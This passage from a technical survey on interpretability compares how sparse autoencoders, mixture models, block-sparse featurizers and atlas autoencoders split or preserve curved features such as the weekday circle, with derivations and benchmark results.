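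A better defence of mixtures is that they need components only for combinations that occur. The total of 84 assumes that every weekday occurs with every month, but in real text many combinations of features are rare or impossible. Thanksgiving in the United States always falls on a Thursday in November, so one component could cover many activations that carry both features. Its centroid may then represent this frequent combination, while the loadings describe the variation around it.

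*From Directions to Regions* reports a result that fits this account. For Gemma-2-2B, the centroids alone were enough to control answers about a city's continent, country or language, which usually go together. On multiple-choice questions, the mixture had to isolate the position of the correct answer, which can combine with any subject matter, and accuracy fell from 80% to 39% without the loadings. This evidence is only suggestive because the two tasks differ in other ways, but we would expect it if centroids represent common combinations and loadings represent properties that vary freely.

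### An experiment that could decide

A direct test would vary two features independently and check whether their effects add up. For weekdays and months, we could write prompts for all 84 combinations, with many different wordings for each, and average the activations at a token that carries both features. Call the average for day d and month m a(d, m). If the activation is a sum, then

$$a(d,m) = c + u(d) + v(m),$$

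where c is a constant vector, u(d) depends only on the day and v(m) only on the month. The step from Monday to Tuesday should then be the same in March as in October:

$$a(\text{Tue},\text{Mar}) - a(\text{Mon},\text{Mar}) = a(\text{Tue},\text{Oct}) - a(\text{Mon},\text{Oct}).$$

Under the additive model, measuring 18 of the 84 combinations (every day in January and every month on a Monday) would be enough to predict the other 66. If the predictions matched the measured averages to within sampling error, the additive model would have passed a demanding test. If each combination instead formed a compact cluster far from its predicted position, a mixture would be the better description.

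A network might add the two features but weaken the weekday part whenever a month is also present. The steps would then have the same direction but different lengths. A block-sparse featurizer can still represent this by shortening the weekday block's code, so only a change in direction would be strong evidence against the additive model.

Even if the averages are additive, a mixture could still fit them, because enough joint charts can approximate any surface. To tell the two models apart, we could train both on general text with some combinations removed, such as every mention of a Thursday in August, and then test them on those combinations. An additive model that had learned both features should reconstruct the new activations about as well as familiar ones by reusing its weekday and month pieces. A mixture of joint charts would have no component for the missing combination, so it should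 do worse there than on combinations it saw in training.

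## Does a set of charts keep a curved feature in one piece?

Even when weekdays appear without months or any other feature, so that a mixture has no sums to deal with, it may divide the week among seven components. Someone who examines one of them will find a feature for Wednesday, for example, and no sign that it belongs to a circle. Sparse autoencoders break up curved features in a similar way, and researchers have studied their case more closely, so it is a useful comparison for charts.

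### Capture, tiling and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues give an exact definition of what it would mean for an SAE to keep a feature together. Let 𝓜 be a curved feature with span dimension k. The SAE captures 𝓜 at precision ε if there is a fixed group S of at most k latents such that

$$\Big\|x - \sum_{i\in S} z_i(x)\,D_i\Big\| \le \varepsilon \qquad\text{for every } x \text{ in } \mathcal{M}.$$

Here z_i(x) is the entry of latent i and D_i is its direction. The same few latents have to rebuild every point on the feature.

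In tiling, different latents represent different stretches of the curve. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two forms. In shattering, the sets of latents active at different points hardly overlap, as when an SAE has one latent for each day. In dilution, the sets overlap, but no group of k latents is enough for the whole curve. For instance, five latents might be active on Monday and five on Tuesday, with three in common, and the whole week might use twenty. The total number of latents is often about ten times the span dimension.

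The limit of k latents is strict for an ordinary SAE because its latent activations can't be negative, which is also true of SMixAE. Two latents can explain at most three quarters of the variance of a circle centred on the SAE's zero point. Four latents, one for each end of two perpendicular axes, can reconstruct the circle exactly. This arrangement doesn't meet the definition, though few people would call it fragmented.

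Bhalla and colleagues also prove that capture follows if some group of k latents spans exactly the feature's subspace, reconstruction is accurate, and any two directions in the dictionary have a cosine similarity below 1/(2k − 1). That limit is 1/3 for a circle and 1/11 for a curve that spans six dimensions. The proof assumes an idealized procedure for choosing the code, and it doesn't show that training will find such a dictionary.

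### Why a sparse autoencoder gains by tiling

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents on points from a circle of radius 1. The loss was the squared error plus λ times the sum of the code's entries. With more latents, each latent was active on a shorter arc, and the loss fell slightly.

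A short calculation shows where the gain comes from. Suppose N latents point in evenly spaced directions and the two nearest latents rebuild each point exactly. Their entries then add up, on average, to

$$\frac{N}{\pi}\tan\frac{\pi}{N}.$$

The entries for a point on the circle add up to 1.27 on average with four latents, 1.05 with eight and 1.006 with 24. The sum can't fall below 1, because the latents' directions have length 1 and so the entries must add up to at least the length of the point. Four latents already rebuild the circle perfectly, so the extra ones only lower the penalty. With λ = 0.1, going from 4 to 24 latents lowers the loss by about 0.03, compared with a loss of 1 for an SAE that ignores the circle.

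A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but tiling also lowers its error. If only one latent can be active for the circle, the average squared error is 18% of the squared length with four latents, 5% with eight and 0.6% with 24. Under either design, training favors narrow latents because the loss doesn't reward keeping the circle in one piece.

### The cost to rare features

Latents that tile a common feature are not available for anything else. Michaud and colleagues model this as a problem of allocation. Feature i occurs with frequency p_i, and the SAE's loss on it when it has n_i latents is L_i(n_i). Training then minimises

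$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \qquad\text{with}\qquad \sum_i n_i = N.$$

If every feature is a single direction, one latent per feature is enough, and the best SAE covers the N most common features. A curved feature is different because its loss may keep falling as it gets more latents. Michaud and colleagues assume that frequencies fall as i to the power −(1 + α) and that the loss on each feature falls as n to the power −β. If β is larger than α, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, it grows only as

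$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large covers only about five times as many features. Even one curved feature can greatly reduce coverage. In one simulation, tiling helped only with the most common feature, and every other feature needed just one latent, yet an SAE with 100 million latents covered only 3 million features.

Whether real SAEs are in this position depends on two unknown exponents, α and β. Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 for hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions. They estimate α at 0.5 to 0.7 from how often the latents of published SAEs are active. But the slopes they fitted, −0.57 and −0.74, correspond to −(1 + α) in their formula, which would make α negative and remove the problem. A more speculative estimate of α, based on how fast language models improve with size, is 0.07 to 0.34, which would be just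 high enough for the problem to arise.

Their best evidence against the worry comes from changing the data so that the points varied in length between 0.5 and 2. The loss then stopped falling at about two latents per dimension, one for each end of each axis. Real features also vary in strength, as the weekday cone shows.

A likely reason is that these SAEs use a fixed threshold to keep a latent's arc short. Suppose a latent is active when the activation's component along its direction exceeds 0.9. If the activation has length 1, the latent covers 26 degrees on either side of its direction. At length 2 it covers 63 degrees, and at length 0.5 it is never active. So the latent can't cover the same arc at every length. The same limit may not apply to a TopK SAE, which compares latents with one another, because doubling the activation doubles all the scores and leaves their order unchanged. The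 experiments with varying length used ReLU and JumpReLU models (JumpReLU sets entries below a learned threshold to zero), so they don't rule out tiling in TopK models.

### From synthetic shapes to Llama

Bhalla and colleagues first looked for capture in data whose features they knew. They made six versions each of eight kinds of shape, including circles, spheres, Möbius strips and helices. They placed these 48 features in random subspaces of a 128-dimensional space and added four at a time to make two million training activations. They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, setting the number of active latents to values between 3 and 25.

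Capture was scored by picking, one at a time, the latents whose directions best explained a feature's known contribution, then rebuilding the contribution from those latents alone. With the smallest budgets of active latents, unrelated features shared latents, and no compact group covered a shape. Capture was best with about four active latents. With larger budgets it worsened again, as more and more redundant latents became active at each point, a regime called dilution.

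Even the best score can't represent full capture. The shapes span 2.6 dimensions on average, so four of them need ten or eleven active latents, but a budget of four allows only about one per shape. "Capture" in this experiment therefore means that the SAE came closest to a compact group.

The same group then tested their SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, which had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, usually with 64 to 256 active. The five designs were the standard one with a penalty on the entries, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK (which shares its budget of active latents across a batch) and Matryoshka (which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones). The test features included ages, temperatures, colours, weekdays and years. On average, the variance explained kept rising as they added latents and levelled off only well beyond each feature's span dimension.

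This result is harder to interpret than the synthetic one, because nobody knows what a weekday contributes to a real activation. The weekday prompts also varied the time of day, so some of the extra latents may have described the time. The ban on negative entries could account for another factor of up to two. But the responses of individual latents also point to fragmentation. Bhalla and colleagues coloured points in the space around the weekday circle by their most active latent, and found that different latents were most active around different days. TopK SAEs separated the days by angle, while standard SAEs separated them with flat boundaries.

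Years were more complicated, because most SAEs had some latents for the last digit, active once every ten years, and others for the decade. Ten latents of each kind could together identify a hundred years. A latent for years ending in 7 covers ten separate stretches of the curve, so it isn't local like a chart. Someone who looked only at neighbouring years would miss this pattern.

Different SAEs divided the curves differently, and their latents matched poorly across SAEs. On a given curve, though, the SAEs' codes arranged the points in very similar ways. The whole set of latents preserves the geometry, and the task is to identify which latents belong to the set.

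### Finding the pieces of a tiled feature

Two latents that cover different stretches of a curve are seldom active together, and this can itself be a clue. Bhalla and colleagues look for it with the Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets that each point up or down. They record only whether each latent is active (s_i = 1) or inactive (s_i = −1), and fit

$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_is_j + \sum_i h_is_i\Big).$$

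h_i accounts for how often latent i is active overall. The coupling J_ij is positive if, after accounting for the other latents, latents i and j tend to be active together, and negative if they tend not to be. Under the model, a coupling of zero means that the two latents are independent given the others.

The signs also distinguish the three regimes. For a group G of latents, the average sign over all pairs is

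$$\rho(G) = \binom{|G|}{2}^{-1}\sum_{i<j \,\in\, G}\mathrm{sign}(J_{ij}).$$

Under capture, G is small and ρ is close to 1. If seven latents each cover one day, the two latents in each of the 21 pairs are mutually exclusive and ρ is −1. Dilution gives a large group with mixed signs and a ρ near zero, which makes it the hardest regime to recognize.

Bhalla and colleagues find groups without labels by clustering the latents according to the absolute size of their couplings. They then check that each group's codes vary in only a few dimensions. On an SAE for Llama, this recovered temperature, colours and political leaning. It also found a feature they had not been looking for, which tracks measurement error and imprecision in scientific text.

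Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of measuring how closely latents are related, using three known latents each for colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation (how often one latent is active given that another is) separated the three features most clearly. The test was small, and they call the whole approach a workaround. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* reports trying correlations and Ising-style couplings on SAEs for vision models without much success.

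It is also harder to tell whether two latents exclude each other when both are rare. If each is active on one token in 10,000, they would both be active on the same token by chance only once in 100 million tokens, so showing that they occur together less often than that takes a very large sample.

### Are charts only larger tiles?

A sceptic could say that a mixture of local linear models has the same problem as a tiled SAE:

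1. Each chart covers one stretch of a curved feature.
2. The number of charts depends on the model's capacity and the density of the data, and the feature has no say in it.
3. Nothing in the model records which charts belong together.

If all three claims hold, the interpreter gets a pile of patches instead of a pile of directions. Each claim is partly right.

A single chart can span the whole weekday circle if its component has two or more loadings. Steering experiments provide some evidence on whether trained components do this. In *MAxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) tested how well different methods locate concepts that take many values. For weekdays, they picked the one mixture component most associated with the concept and drew random points from its flat piece. They then mixed these points into a model's activations while it answered unrelated prompts.

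A language model gave the answers separate scores from 0 to 2 for mentioning days, fluency, following the instruction and covering a variety of days. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these four scores, so a component that only produced "Wednesday" would score close to zero.

| Source of the points | Gemma-3-1B | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected SAE latents | 0.61 | 1.31 | 1.40 | 0.54 |
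| One mixture component | 1.34 | 1.51 | 0.32 | 1.55 |
| One factor analyzer fitted to weekday prompts | 1.80 | 1.84 | 1.80 | 1.72 |
| Smooth curve through the days | – | 1.93 | 1.71 | 1.73 |

In three of the four models, one component was enough to produce a variety of days. In Llama it failed, either because no component covers the week or because the selection picked a poor one. The factor analyzer fitted only to activations for weekday prompts did well in every model, which shows that a single flat piece in the right place can produce a variety of days. The mixture, in contrast, was fitted to general text and used examples of the concept only to select a component.

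The variety of days is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model steered to talk about days might produce various days whichever point is used. Appapogu and colleagues also drew points in all directions around a concept's average activation, ignoring any axes. In Gemma-3-1B, these points scored 1.39 on average over six concepts, about the same as the mixture's 1.40. In the other models they did much worse, so the axes matter more there. The SAE latents had no such centre to start from, which may explain much of their disadvantage. None of these scores shows that a point near Tuesday produces "Tuesday".

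With more components, a mixture can split a curved feature into finer pieces, and common stretches get more of them. But the shape of the feature also matters. Suppose the strength of the weekday feature varies so much that its activations fill a disc evenly. One Gaussian then comes within 1 − ln 2 ≈ 0.31 of the best possible average log-likelihood, so extra components can't gain more than that. For a thin circle, eight tangent components gained at least 2.5. Variation in strength therefore reduces how much a mixture gains by tiling the feature, much as it stopped the ReLU SAEs from tiling. Most of the Llama components in *From Directions to Regions* stayed broad even in the largest mixture.

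The parameters of a mixture don't specify which charts belong together. The couplings that help with SAEs don't help either, because components compete for each activation. Any two components are therefore rarely active together, whether they describe Monday and Tuesday or Monday and Arabic.

The positions of the centroids can partly show which charts belong to the same feature. Bhalla and colleagues analyse models that represent a feature by points on it, and their reasoning also applies to centroids. If each centroid lies within ε of its feature, the centroids leave no gaps wider than ε, and different features are at least δ apart, then linking all pairs of centroids closer than a chosen distance between 2ε and δ − 2ε gives one connected group per feature. With enough centroids, the resulting graph can also show whether a feature closes into a loop.

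Linking components with nearby centroids recovers a curved feature only when features appear separately. If weekday and month features are added together in the same activation, the centroid for Monday in March lies near those for Tuesday in March and Monday in April. The graph then joins all the combinations into one large surface, and the weekdays do not form a separate circle. Linking components that often share responsibility for the same activation would produce the same surface.

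Even a chart that covers only one stretch of the feature captures the order of points within it, which a single latent does not. A latent for Wednesday is most active at Wednesday and less active on both sides, so an intermediate value could mean Tuesday or Thursday. The sign of a chart's coordinate distinguishes the two. The sceptic's argument is strongest against a mixture of short tangent pieces, but even there it overlooks the order inside each piece. It fails against a component that spans the whole feature, because that component keeps the feature in one piece.

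### Four tests of coherence

Four tests can make the comparison between models more exact:

- **One unit.** A single chart, expert or block, or one small fixed group of latents, rebuilds the feature at all of its values.
- **Continuous coordinates.** As an activation moves along the feature, its coordinates change without jumps.
- **Recorded neighbours.** If several units share the feature, the model records which of them adjoin.
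- **Interventions on the feature.** Changing the coordinates moves the activation along the feature, and the network's output passes through the values in between.

A model can pass one test of whether it keeps a curved feature in one piece and fail another. A spanning chart keeps the circle in one unit and has continuous coordinates, but it also contains the empty middle, so most changes to those coordinates leave the circle. With a tangent chart, an intervention can move through nearby days in order, but it soon leaves the curve. If we start at Wednesday and move along the tangent to the point closest to Thursday, we are still 0.38 times the circle's radius away from Thursday. Moving along the tangent never reaches Friday's direction, because it is more than 90 degrees from Wednesday's. To go further, we have to change charts, which requires a transition map.

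The table applies the tests to the main kinds of model. An entry marked "measured" comes from an experiment, and one marked "inferred" follows only from the model's design.

| Model | One unit | Continuous coordinates | Recorded neighbours | Interventions on the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | No (measured) | Smooth responses to years (measured), jumps when the active set changes (inferred) | No, but couplings recover some groups (measured) | Weekday score of 0.54 to 1.40 (measured) |
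| Mixture of factor analyzers | Sometimes for weekdays, poor on sums (measured) | Only within a component (inferred) | No, but centroids give a partial graph (inferred) | Weekday score of 0.32 to 1.55 (measured) |
| Switch and Scale SAEs | No (inferred) | Jumps within and between experts (inferred) | No (inferred) | Similar to a sparse autoencoder (inferred) |
| SMixAE | Partly, on synthetic sums (measured) | While the expert stays selected (inferred) | No (inferred) | Only within a wedge of the plane (inferred) |
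| Block-sparse featurizer | Often, but some features split (measured) | While the block stays active (inferred) | Not needed for one block, absent if the feature splits (inferred) | Steers an image generator (measured) |

The weekday scores measure whether steering produces a variety of days in fluent text, which is easier than moving through the week in order. They are the closest available measurement for the last column. The entries for the two gated designs are mostly inferences because their tests covered reconstruction and redundancy, not individual curves.

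The clearest example of a feature held in one unit comes from InceptionV1, an older image classifier. Researchers had found neurons in it that each detect curved lines within a narrow range of orientations, and later found SAE latents that divide the orientations more finely. Fel and colleagues trained a block-sparse featurizer on the same network and found a single block that was active at every orientation and represented them as one closed loop.

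The block could use up to 16 dimensions, far more than a circle needs, but three patterns accounted for 89% of its variance. The strongest completes one cycle as the line turns through 360 degrees, another completes two, and the last completes three. The two-cycle pattern returns to the same value when the line turns by 180 degrees, which explains why some of the network's curve neurons respond the same way to both orientations. This relationship would be hard to see if each orientation had a separate latent.

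### Blocks split features too

Block-sparse featurizers don't always keep a feature together. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, from August 2026, trained ten of them on the same synthetic sums of four features, changing only the random starting point. Each had a generous 256 blocks of three dimensions for 128 features. Line segments, spheres, helices and tori nearly always ended up in one block. Other shapes, such as discs and rolled-up sheets, needed one block in some runs and two in others, and sometimes even eight weren't enough. Every feature fitted into one block in at least one of the ten runs, so a single block could capture any of these shapes.

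The paper calls this tiling, but it differs from tiling in SAEs. When two blocks share a feature, each describes it along its own axes, nearly perpendicular to the other's, rather than covering a separate stretch of it. Their sum gives the whole shape. For a circle, such a split would put the horizontal coordinate in one block and the vertical coordinate in the other. The two blocks don't become finer as the dictionary grows, though SAE tiles can.

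Changing the number of blocks to 128 or 512 did not prevent splitting. To see how splitting arises, the experimenters followed 83 pairs of blocks through training. Both blocks in a pair began to specialize in the same feature at about the same time, and their subspaces came to overlap about twice as much as those of random pairs. The subspaces then moved apart until they were almost perpendicular.

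The paper's tentative explanation is that both blocks first learn the feature's strongest axis. Each block then learns only from the activations on which it is selected, which strengthens whatever makes it different from the other. Once each covers variation that the other misses, removing either would increase the error, so training keeps both. This explanation doesn't fit well with the fact that two perpendicular blocks rebuild a feature best when both are active. A budget of four blocks for four features discourages this, and the pairs were not often active together. The paper says that the phenomenon isn't fully understood.

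The proposed remedy, Tournament Top-K, changes how the model selects its blocks. For each activation, it goes through the blocks from the longest code to the shortest:

1. If a block's overlap with every block already accepted is at most 0.1, the model accepts it.
2. If the overlap with an accepted block is larger, the model skips the new block and records a win for the accepted one.
3. The model stops when it has accepted k blocks.

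Two blocks that share a feature can then no longer be active together. Each wins some of the time, so each has to learn to rebuild the whole feature alone, which makes them more alike. Once their overlap passes 0.5, the block that has won more often excludes the other from then on whenever they compete.

The method needs both thresholds because many pairs overlap early in training and later settle on different features. Only about a third of the pairs that reach 0.1 are real splits, so a permanent decision at that point would often be wrong. Pairs that don't share a feature rarely reach 0.5. The tournament starts after about 16 passes through the data so that the blocks can specialize first.

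On synthetic data in which some features tend to occur together, the remedy increased the share of curved features that the model recovered well, from 77% to 90%. The number of active blocks again matched the true number of features. The paper doesn't report the remedy's effect on a real network.

The need for a remedy for splitting may be greater in vision models. The same researchers trained ordinary block-sparse featurizers with 64 active blocks on two vision models, DINOv3 and CLIP, and found that most of the features they tested were split among several blocks. They had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see the effect of removing a feature.

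## What happens at the boundaries between charts

As an activation moves along a curved feature, it crosses from one chart to the next. At the boundary, the feature's value changes smoothly, but the chart number changes abruptly and the local coordinate usually jumps too.

### Where one component takes over from another

For two components A and B, the logarithm of the ratio of their responsibilities at an activation x is

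$$\log\frac{r_A}{r_B} = \log\frac{\pi_A}{\pi_B} - \tfrac12\log\frac{|C_A|}{|C_B|} - \tfrac12 (x-\mu_A)^\top C_A^{-1}(x-\mu_A) + \tfrac12 (x-\mu_B)^\top C_B^{-1}(x-\mu_B).$$

The boundary is the set of points where this expression is zero. Since the expression contains squares and products of the coordinates of x, the boundary is generally a quadratic surface, such as an ellipsoid or a hyperboloid. In the earlier example with a horizontal component A and a vertical component B, it is a hyperbola that crosses B's axis at heights of about 0.15 and −0.19. The gap between those heights splits B's region in two.

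If the two covariances are equal, the squared terms cancel and the boundary is a plane. Suppose that the weights are equal too, that both clouds are spherical with variance s² in every direction, and that their centres are a distance D apart. Let u be the distance from the plane halfway between the centres, counted as positive on A's side. Then

$$\log\frac{r_A}{r_B} = \frac{Du}{s^2}, \qquad r_A = \frac{1}{1+e^{-Du/s^2}}.$$

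A's responsibility rises from 10% where Du/s² = −ln 9 to 90% where Du/s² = ln 9, over a distance of 2 ln 9 · s²/D, or about 4.4 s²/D. This zone is 2.2 standard deviations wide when the centres are two standard deviations apart, and 0.44 standard deviations wide when they are ten apart.

In a space with many dimensions, small differences between components add up. If the centres differ by 0.1s in each of 3,584 coordinates, then D is 0.1s × √3584, or about 6s, and only about 0.4% of the activations that the two components generate have a responsibility between 10% and 90%. If the centres differed by 0.1s in only one coordinate, nearly every activation would have a responsibility close to one half. Differences in noise level also add up. If two components share a centre and axes but one has 10% more noise variance in every coordinate, a typical activation from the quieter component has a probability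 density about 2,700 times higher under that component than under the other.

So the assignment is usually close to all-or-nothing. But coordinates in which the components agree cancel out of the ratio, so two neighbouring charts on the same circle can still share responsibility over a wide zone, even in a space with many dimensions. These models also treat the noise in each coordinate as independent. If the real deviations are correlated, the mixture counts the same evidence many times, and a responsibility of 0.999 is overconfident.

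### A circle with eight charts

Take the circle of radius r again and centre eight tangent charts at angles of 0°, 45°, 90° and so on. If chart k has its centre at angle φ_k, the point at angle θ has the local coordinate

$$t_k = r\sin(\theta-\varphi_k),$$

which runs from −0.38r to 0.38r within the chart's own arc.

At 22.5°, chart 1 takes over from chart 0. The axis turns by 45° and the coordinate drops from 0.38r to −0.38r, from one end of its range to the other. The rebuilt activation moves by only 0.04r, because both lines pass close to the circle there. Over the full circle, the reconstruction traces an almost closed octagon, while the coordinate plotted against angle forms a sawtooth with eight teeth.

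The coordinate follows a regular sawtooth only if all eight axes point the same way round the circle. The sign of each axis is arbitrary, so this happens in only two of the 2⁸ = 256 equally good versions of this set of charts. If chart 1's axis is reversed, the coordinate is 0.38r on both sides of the first boundary, then falls as the angle continues to rise.

With noise of 0.05r in every direction, responsibility shifts from 10% to 90% for the next chart over about 9° of each 45° arc. Inside that zone, averaging the two charts' reconstructions works, but averaging their coordinates does not. Halfway across, the coordinates are 0.38r and −0.38r, which average to zero. In either chart, zero is the coordinate of the chart's centre, which is 22.5° away from the point being represented.

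These neighbours are mirror images, so the quadratic boundary between them splits into two straight lines. One is the mirror line through the centre of the circle. The other is perpendicular to it, about 1.12r from the centre, a little beyond the point where the two axes cross. Past this second line, activations on each side of the mirror line go to the component on the other side. For a feature like the weekday, whose strength varies, an unusually strong activation near a boundary can therefore end up in the wrong chart.

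### Translating between two charts

Suppose that chart a has centre c_a and perpendicular axes of length one, the columns of A_a. The coordinates t_a then describe the point c_a + A_a t_a. Chart b gives the same point the coordinates

$$t_b = A_b^\top A_a\,t_a + A_b^\top(c_a-c_b).$$

This transition map is affine: it multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant. For factor analyzers, the loadings replace A_a and the matrix that computes the posterior mean replaces A_b^⊤. Rotating a component's loadings changes its coordinates, and the transition map changes to match.

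For neighbouring charts on the circle, with all axes pointing the same way, the map is roughly

$$t_{k+1} = 0.71\,t_k - 0.69\,r.$$

At t_k = 0.38r this gives −0.42r, whereas the activation's own coordinate is −0.38r, because the map converts the point on the first chart's line, which lies slightly outside the circle. Mapping to the neighbouring chart and back turns t into 0.5t + 0.20r. This halves the distance to t = 0.40r, where the two lines cross, so only the crossing point keeps its original coordinate. A transition map between flat charts on a curve is therefore a good approximation only near the boundary.

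We can recover the angle from the chart number and the coordinate together:

$$\theta = \varphi_k + \arcsin\!\left(\frac{s_k t_k}{r}\right),$$

where s_k is 1 or −1 according to the direction of the chart's axis. A coordinate of 0.26r in the chart centred at 135° gives 150°, if that chart's axis points forwards. The formula needs a radius and a table of angles and signs. One can compute these from the centroids and axes, but only after working out that these eight charts belong together and in what order.

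### Misreading a chart

If chart numbers are treated as feature labels, the label will sometimes change when the feature has not. For example, if Monday is at 0° and the days are evenly spaced, Thursday is at 154.3°, only 3.2° from the boundary at 157.5°, and Friday is equally close to the boundary at 202.5°. The chart between those boundaries contains no day, but with noise of 0.05r it receives about 13% of the Thursday activations and 13% of the Friday ones. An interpreter who looked at its examples might search for what these Thursdays have in common, though only noise separates them from the other Thursdays.

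The local coordinate causes a different error. A linear probe predicts a property as a weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose a probe fitted in one chart predicts the time of the week well there. In the next chart it is wrong by 45°, or 21 hours, and in the opposite chart by 84 hours. Fitting one probe to the coordinates of all eight charts doesn't help. Even if every axis points the same way, the coordinate alone accounts for only about 1.6% of the variance, since each chart covers an eighth of the circle and (1/8)² is 1/64. A probe with a separate constant and slope for each chart works, and so does a probe on the position in the plane, if one reads the angle from its two outputs.

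The boundaries can also move between training runs, since rotating all the charts together on a uniform circle doesn't change the fit. If two runs settle at unrelated rotations, two activations that share a chart in one run have a two-thirds chance of sharing one in the other. Changing from eight evenly spaced charts to nine leaves at most one boundary in place.

### Putting charts into one coordinate system

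Researchers ran into these problems soon after local linear models were introduced, and several proposed the same kind of solution. An affine map, g = L_k t_k + l_k, converts each chart's own coordinates t_k into shared global coordinates g. Where charts overlap, their maps must give the same point the same global coordinates.

Sam Roweis, Lawrence Saul and Geoffrey Hinton called this global coordination and built it into the training of a mixture of factor analyzers. Their method maximizes

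$$\sum_n \Big[\log p(x_n) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(g,k\mid x_n)\,\|\,p(g,k\mid x_n)\big)\Big], \qquad q(g,k\mid x)=q(g\mid x)\,q(k\mid x).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they differ. The mixture's distribution p for g can have a separate peak for each component that might have produced the point. But q(g | x) is a single Gaussian, so the penalty is small only when the peaks coincide because all plausible components put the point in the same global position. The objective never exceeds the ordinary log-likelihood, so raising it raises a lower bound on how well the mixture fits. As with EM, training can stop at a local optimum.

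Matthew Brand's charting method, from 2002, separates the steps. It first fits charts, with a preference for neighbouring charts that have similar orientations. It then chooses the maps that minimise

$$\sum_n \sum_{j<k} r_{nj}\,r_{nk}\,\big\|(L_j t_{nj}+l_j)-(L_k t_{nk}+l_k)\big\|^2 .$$

With the charts fixed, fitting the maps is a least-squares problem with a closed-form solution, so local optima are not a concern. Only points for which two charts share responsibility contribute to the fit. The problem also needs a constraint to rule out the solution in which every map sends everything to zero.

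In the same year, Yee Whye Teh and Roweis proposed an alignment that works on any collection of local models after training. It gives each point the global position

$$g_n = \sum_k r_{nk}(L_k t_{nk}+l_k).$$

It then finds the weights w_nm that best rebuild each original point from its nearest neighbours, and chooses the maps so that the same weights also rebuild the global positions:

$$\text{minimise}\quad \sum_n \Big\|g_n-\sum_m w_{nm}\,g_m\Big\|^2,$$

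with the mean and covariance of the g_n held fixed. This is an eigenvalue problem without local optima, and its size depends on the number of charts and axes, not on the number of points.

The guarantees of Brand's method and of Teh and Roweis's cover only the best maps for given charts, not whether good global coordinates exist in the chosen number of dimensions. One global coordinate is enough for the years from 1900 to 1999, which form an open curve, but not for the circle. If the coordinate rises steadily through all eight charts, it has risen by the whole circumference when it returns to the first, so some pair of neighbours must disagree. With two global coordinates, the maps can lay the eight segments out as an octagon, and neighbours agree exactly at its corners. A closed feature therefore needs as many global coordinates as the number of dimensions a flat space must have to hold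 it without overlaps.

### The Möbius strip

On the circle, we could reverse some axes until all eight pointed the same way around, but this is impossible on a Möbius strip, a band whose ends are joined with a half twist.

We can cover a closed band with a ring of charts that each have one coordinate along the band and one across it. For each pair of neighbouring charts, we record a sign: 1 if their across-coordinates point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite ways. We then multiply the signs around the band. Reversing the across-axis of one chart changes the signs it shares with its two neighbours, so the product stays the same. On an ordinary band the product is 1, so we can reverse axes until every sign is 1. On a Möbius strip the product is −1, so at least one pair of neighbours has across-coordinates that point in opposite ways, however we choose the axes.

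No training method can remove this obstacle, because it is a property of the strip's shape. The strip fits in three dimensions, so describing it without conflict takes three global coordinates instead of two. The product of signs is the simplest version of a general test, which translates a direction from chart to chart around a loop and checks whether it returns unchanged.

### Autoencoders with overlapping charts

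A newer approach leaves each chart its own coordinates and learns the translations. Coomans, Nimier-David and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Atlas Autoencoders and Self-Supervised Chart Selection*, give each chart c an encoder, which turns an input x into a Gaussian with mean μ_c(x) and covariance Σ_c(x) in that chart's coordinates z, and a decoder g_c, which turns z back into an input. The charts can bend, unlike those of a factor analyzer. Training maximizes

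$$-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(c\mid x)\,\|\,p(c)\big)+\sum_c q(c\mid x)\Big[\mathbb{E}\log p(x\mid z,c)-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid c,x)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)\Big].$$

Here q(c | x) is the gate's probability for chart c. The term in brackets is higher when the chart reconstructs the input well and lower when its codes stray from a standard normal distribution. The expression is a lower bound on the log-likelihood for any choice of gate.

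Coomans and colleagues use a gate that does not depend on reconstruction. A chart's score is the log density of μ_c(x) under a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance I + Σ_c(x), so an input goes to the chart that places it nearest its own centre, with some allowance for uncertainty. They argue that a gate based on reconstruction sends too few inputs to charts that start out badly. Their comparison supports this on two of three image data sets, but on the third, handwritten digits, a gate based on the full bound, including reconstruction, produced slightly better samples. All their runs also add a strong term that pushes the charts towards equal use, much like the load balancing in Switch SAEs, so the boundaries do not depend only on the density of the data.

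After training, they construct the overlaps. The transition map from chart a to chart b decodes with a and encodes with b, and a round trip does this in both directions:

$$\psi_{ab}(z)=\mu_b(g_a(z)), \qquad R_{ab}=\psi_{ba}\circ\psi_{ab}.$$

In a true atlas, R_ab would return every point of the overlap to where it started. The method looks for a portal, a Gaussian region in a's coordinates where the gate gives a and b equal probability and the round trip preserves the region's mean and covariance. This requirement is weak, because a round trip that reflected the region about its centre would also preserve the mean and covariance while sending every point to the opposite side. The paper acknowledges this gap and offers an optional further training step that penalizes the distance between each point and its image. Neither the portal search nor the further training enforces the condition for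 three overlapping charts, that going from a to b to c should match going from a to c directly.

Unlike ordinary mixtures, the model also records which charts are neighbours. It draws samples from chart a, decodes them, and counts how often the gate assigns them to chart b. These frequencies define a graph. A path between two distant inputs follows the most probable route through this graph, crossing each boundary at a portal. On digits, the charts for 4 and 9 were strongly connected, while those for 2 and 0 were barely connected.

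The paper proves that a single chart of this kind cannot cover a closed shape, because no closed shape matches an unbounded flat space point for point. A circle or a sphere needs at least two charts. The spanning charts of factor analyzers avoid this limit only by including points that are not on the feature. On pictures of clothing, ten charts scored 37.7 on a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images, against 83.3 for one autoencoder with the same number of parameters. The single autoencoder was slightly better at reconstruction, 31.3 against 32.8. The evidence that paths stay on the data consists of example images and of trajectories on a synthetic surface with two holes. Coomans and colleagues did not test the method on language models.

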